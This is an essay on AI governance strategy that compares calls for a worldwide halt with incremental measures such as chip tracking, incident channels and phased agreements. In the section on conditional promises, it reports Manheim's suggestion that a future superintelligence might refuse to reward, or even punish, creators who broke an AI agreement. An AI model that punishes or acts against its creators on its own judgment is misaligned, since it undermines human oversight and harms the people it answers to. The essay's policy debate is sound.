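Recommending a measure that governments cannot yet carry out is useful if it gets them to prepare. It can do harm if they carry out only part of the measure and that part backfires. People who want limits on AI disagree about which is more likely, mainly because they disagree about how political opinion changes.

### Why ask anyway?

Scher and colleagues call for a worldwide halt while acknowledging that governments won't agree to one now. They want a text ready for when leaders become alarmed enough to use it. Earlier treaties give this idea some support. Most of the delay came before governments wanted an agreement, and the final talks were often short.

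In 2024 the communications manager of MIRI, where they work, wrote that several people had urged the institute to be less bold, save its credibility and stay within the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable. MIRI chose to be candid, partly to bring its ideas into that range. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* adds that officials take a threat more seriously when the people warning them do. Its author recalls encouraging guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material.

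A distant goal also helps governments choose between small steps. Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could start today, such as tracking chips, paying for trial inspections and keeping advanced chip production in a few countries. They also ask governments not to build secret data centres. Every secret site would make a later agreement harder to verify, but a government that never expected an agreement would have little reason to avoid building one.

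Some achievable measures would do little about the danger their supporters fear most. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a hypothetical American company in 2027 that uses an AI system to do its research 50 times faster but doesn't know whether the system is safe. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control, or stop and give up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some earlier risky releases, but it would hardly affect this choice. The law could still be worth passing for other reasons.

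Even supporters of a halt disagree about how far to adapt to current politics. In 2025 people in and around MIRI argued on internet forums about whether to ask for a "treaty" or an "agreement". Some had heard that national security officials thought talk of treaties was naive. "Agreement" wins support more easily but sounds easier to abandon. MIRI used "treaty" in material for a book and "agreement" in its later draft. That draft made a larger concession to politics than the change of name by leaving more of the checking to the United States and China instead of a central authority.

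One participant described MIRI's approach as saying what would work and leaving others to find the best available compromise. This division of labour makes sense as long as the compromise keeps the parts that make the plan work.

### What asking can cost

Suppose a campaign for a halt raises the chance of one from 1% to 3%, but makes politicians so wary of the campaigners that the chance of an incident hotline falls from 70% to 60%. The campaign is then worthwhile only if a halt would do more than five times as much good as the hotline. Someone who thinks a halt would prevent human extinction will believe it would. But nobody can measure how much the campaign reduces the chance of a hotline, and it might even increase it.

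David Manheim argues in *You Aren’t in Charge of the Overton Window* that people greatly overestimate their ability to predict such effects. In 2020 some American activists demanded "Defund the Police", partly to make milder reforms look moderate. Opponents linked every Democratic candidate to the slogan, which was unpopular even among Black voters who supported the underlying reforms.

Caution has failed too. For years, many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, played down their fear that AI could cause human extinction. Then AI improved, the public suddenly became interested, and prominent outsiders began to talk about extinction without any of the groundwork that was supposed to be necessary. Manheim concludes that people should usually say what they believe, though he is unsure how far this applies to diplomacy and legislation.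 If he is right, the best reason to recommend a halt is that one is needed, and the hope of making milder rules look reasonable is a poor one.

Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, accepts that a government could enact a pause, but fears that Congress would pass a domestic ban without an enforceable international treaty, so development would continue elsewhere. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Many potential supporters of a pause care mainly about jobs, energy or the power of large companies, and they could get what they want without a treaty. With elections approaching, they would probably pass a domestic ban and leave the treaty for later.

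Leicht also doubts that the demand helps moderates. Senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill instead of offering a gentler version, and condemning a pause is an easy way for a politician to look reasonable. Leicht would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and finally use narrow regulation to fix the problems auditors found.

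*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that American security officials would oppose a pause that bound only the United States, so the president would veto it or try to negotiate an international one. It also asks what Leicht would do if auditors found an AI system too dangerous. Leicht answers that the prediction about officials is far too specific to rely on. He thinks campaigners might be strong enough to damage their own cause but too weak to control the final law.

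Leicht is more convincing about the half-finished pause, because Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months. But he doesn't really answer the question about auditors, and his plan would be stronger if it specified in advance what finding would stop a model. So far there is little sign that the bill crowded out moderate proposals. Members of both parties introduced the more moderate FRONTIER Act four months later, though nobody can tell whether the earlier bill helped or hindered them.

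### Leicht's case for waiting

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the US–China talks of 2026, argues that a meaningful agreement is nearly impossible to reach before AI does serious harm.

He begins with countries' competing interests. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help and has no AI rules that it wants other countries to copy. It would distrust a Chinese proposal, and countries that supported one could lose access to American chips. Both powers increasingly guard their models as strategic secrets, so they now have more to lose from inspections. Smaller countries have little leverage, and the two powers may suspect them of wanting limits only to catch up.

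Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht points to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to advanced chips. The plan put only some EU countries in the top tier, and it put India in the second. Leicht argues that governments in the lower tiers would have threatened and bargained to move up if they had understood the value of computing power, but they hardly reacted.

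Diplomacy is also slow, so governments may change their minds about AI several times before they finish a treaty. The EU's AI Act started as technical legislation on consumer products. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers, reopened old compromises and nearly abandoned the law. Treaty talks that start with deepfakes could similarly turn into arguments about military power.

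Leicht therefore expects reactive agreements, each about one problem. Possible triggers include an AI-assisted attack, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue groups, an arms race that the leaders can no longer sustain, or economic disruption that drives mass migration. Leaders would negotiate in a hurry with whichever advisers were available. Leicht argues that experts should prepare by writing short texts in the language of the officials who would use them, with parts leaders could adopt separately. They should also educate governments that might broker a deal, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India.

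### Does his argument hold up?

Leicht's examples support preparation more than waiting. He admits that the 2015 Iran deal, which he praises, was preventive, since Iran had no bomb. He still counts it as reactive because everyone already knew how destructive nuclear weapons were. By that standard, an agreement reached after today's AI incidents but before superintelligence would also be reactive. The Iran deal also relied on inspectors and legal duties that governments had established decades earlier through much broader agreements.

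Leicht uses the Treaty of Versailles to warn about hurried diplomacy. He says experts had ideas for a better peace, but leaders sidelined them because the public wanted to punish Germany. Leaders could also sideline a good text prepared in advance. The AI Act nearly failed, but it passed, and the EU can now demand frontier models for testing partly because its legislators started early.

A larger problem is that the first serious crisis may come too late. Waiting for one works only if:

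$$\text{time left after the crisis} > \text{time to agree} + \text{time to build what is missing}$$

The "time left" is how long governments have before someone builds an AI system that people cannot control. Suppose that after a crisis, leaders agree in three months but need three more years to build secure monitoring processors. The time left when the crisis began would have to be more than three and a quarter years. If the processors were already built, three months might be enough. Governments could send inspectors while they waited for the processors, but they would still need trained staff and legal powers. So drafting agreements in advance is useful, but governments also need to prepare equipment, people and laws.

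*What exactly would an international AI treaty say?* disputes the importance of drafting in advance, arguing that countries with clear, shared goals will work out strong rules when they negotiate. They may, given time, but the inspection rules for chemical weapons took years to work out, and governments might not have that long after an AI crisis.

The events of 2026 partly support Leicht. In June, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement. Trump and Xi later reached a narrow, bilateral agreement, much as Leicht would have expected. But they agreed to set up the incident channel without a disaster to force them. Leicht had also thought that a wake-up call was becoming less likely as policymakers got used to AI progress, but on 12 September Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads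 of other large companies joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

By November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expected governments to try to control the pace of AI in the near future, and thought this could happen because progress frightens them or because harmful incidents keep occurring. He wants experts to work out mechanisms for this now, since policymakers may otherwise choose a flawed one. He still opposes a pause, but he no longer seems to expect that governments will need one great shock before they act. That makes it more useful to prepare broader measures as well as emergency texts.

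### Ideals and second-best choices

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about justice. John Rawls began with "ideal theory", which describes a just society on the assumption that people follow its rules and conditions are favourable. Non-ideal theory deals with what to do when people break the rules or conditions are unfavourable. The MIRI draft combines the two approaches. It includes inspections and penalties in case governments cheat, but its drafters assume that the most powerful governments will want to sign.

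Amartya Sen objected that people can compare two options without knowing the ideal, just as they can tell which of two mountains is higher without having heard of Everest. Many AI measures can be compared this way. A government can see that prompt incident reports are better than late ones, whether or not it wants an eventual halt.

A. John Simmons replied that reformers also need to know where a step leads, because an immediate improvement may not lead towards the best outcome. This matters when governments choose between publishing AI research, as in Plan A, and restricting it, as in the MIRI draft, because they cannot take back published methods. Gerald Gaus added that people understand arrangements similar to their own much better than very different ones. That is a reason for governments to favour reversible steps while they remain unsure of the goal.

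A related result in economics is the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. When one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting all the others may not be the next best option. Leicht's objection to an American pause without a treaty is an example. The theory means governments should judge a partial plan by its own effects, not by how closely it resembles the full one, but it gives them no general reason to aim low.

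### Writing out how a plan succeeds

The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny, in which someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story where the proposal succeeds. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story would do better by acting differently. For example, if the plan is to reach advanced AI a year before China, the writer has to explain what the United States would do with that year. If the proposal calls for "democratic" development, the writer has to explain who would run the project and how.

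The group found a gap in its own plan this way. In an early version of its scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. The group then realised that much of the technology needed to verify the pause did not exist. It added an emergency programme earlier in the scenario to develop that technology, and changed what it recommends governments do now. The campaign for red lines might have benefited from a similar exercise, because any scenario in which governments met its deadline would have had to include somebody proposing a text.

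A plausible story can still be unlikely. If a plan needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the plan has about an 11% chance of succeeding. The AI Futures Project warns that writers may believe too strongly in a future they have imagined in detail. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) similarly says that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to cling to their first estimate of a risk.

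Testing a plan against several futures would help. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes five futures that combine six major uncertainties in different ways. The scenarios leave out new British policies so that officials can add one and see how it performs in each. An AI agreement that works only if progress is slow, chips stay scarce and both leaders remain in office would probably do badly in such a test.

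### Building an agreement in phases

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, breaks ambitious goals into phases. He proposes national regulation, an international agency, an agreement on advanced chips, and a joint AI project led by the United States and its allies. National regulation would grow in four phases:

1. Companies notify the government of large training runs, then assess the risks first, and may eventually need approval.
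2. They protect their models better. Belfield notes that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.
3. Data centres report how companies use their chips, and auditors check the reports.
4. Regulators use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a model.

Access to chips would be the main incentive at every phase. Companies that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier model, and countries without certified regulation could not import the best ones. The incentive would work better on countries that need foreign chips than on China, which is building its own supply.

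Belfield expected the early steps to create pressure for later ones. This has not happened at the federal level in the United States, because President Trump revoked the order containing the first phase four months after Belfield wrote. The EU's rules have lasted better, probably because legislators would have to repeal them. The early phases of a plan should therefore become law where possible.

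The order of the phases matters too. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of the joint project, when the United States and its allies might be too far ahead for China to accept the terms. *A Narrow Path* starts with the hardest step, the moratorium of "Phase 0", as *Local detours on a narrow path* explains. Scher and colleagues start with modest cooperation between the United States and China, though they present their stages as one possible path, not a recommendation.

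| Stage in the MIRI draft | What the United States and China would do | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule out some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; track chips; study verification | They agreed to keep humans in military decisions |
| 2 | Open secure channels; exchange yearly confidential reports; announce large training runs | They agreed to set up an incident channel |
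| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to verify them | Engineers have prototypes, but there are no talks on limits |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect | None |

(In the last two stages, governments would solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, then develop it with safeguards.)

The stages show that the two governments have started on something useful. But the stages have no dates and no rule for moving from one to the next, so governments could stay at the second indefinitely and still claim progress. Negotiators could fix this by making the early duties trigger later ones. For example, once the incident channel had operated for a year, each government might have to announce large training runs unless it publicly refused.

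### Promises that depend on others

Governments could also promise to accept limits on the condition that their rivals do too. In the earlier example of an AI race, a country did worst if it held back alone. A conditional promise removes that risk when a rival refuses to sign, because both countries would continue to race. But the rival could sign and then cheat, so verification would still be necessary.

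Most treaties take effect only after a set number of countries ratify them. An AI treaty could instead take effect once its members held a set share of computing power. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty with a 90% threshold would need both. Britain or Japan could ratify it in 2027 without having to restrain its companies until the treaty took effect. Because they would give up little by ratifying early, they would also put little pressure on Washington or Beijing.

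A government can also make its promise conditional on the level of danger. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* describes the best version of a pause as a coordinated slowdown that begins at agreed levels of risk, but expresses doubt that the world still has the political capacity to stop. Conditions offer little to a government that expects to win the race, though they help one that fears being left behind.

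In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) suggests an unusual way to deter people from breaking an AI agreement. Governments, companies and the public would declare that nobody should profit from doing so. A future superintelligence that shared human values might learn of this and refuse to reward its creators if they had broken the agreement, or even punish them. The declaration would depend less on everyone signing than most proposals do, because even those who had not signed would have to worry about it. But it would not deter anyone who expected the AI to obey them regardless, and Manheim presents it only as an addition to other rules.

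### Four questions for any recommendation

Anyone who recommends an AI measure should be able to explain who would act, with what power, by when, and what the world would gain if they did only half of it. The answers for five recommendations are quite different:

| Recommendation | Who acts, and with what power? | By when? | What if they do only half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt (MIRI draft) | The United States and China, under an agreement and new inspection laws | No starting date | A halt in the United States alone gains about six months; chip records stay useful |
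| Ban on building data centres | Congress, by law | Once Congress passes it | Development may move abroad |
| Enforceable red lines | Governments, under powers they have yet to create | End of 2026 | States declare what is forbidden, but nobody checks |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Congress, by a law that covers American developers | End of 2028 | Officials learn about some unreleased models |
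| Verification tools | Research agencies, with money from Congress | 2029 to 2032 for secure processors, if work starts in 2027 | Simpler tools can still support inspections |

A poor answer to the last question is a reason to try redesigning a measure before dropping it. Congress could, for instance, pass a law for an American pause that would take effect only once China accepted the same limits and inspectors could check compliance. It could fund the inspectors and their equipment now, since both would be useful even if the pause never began.
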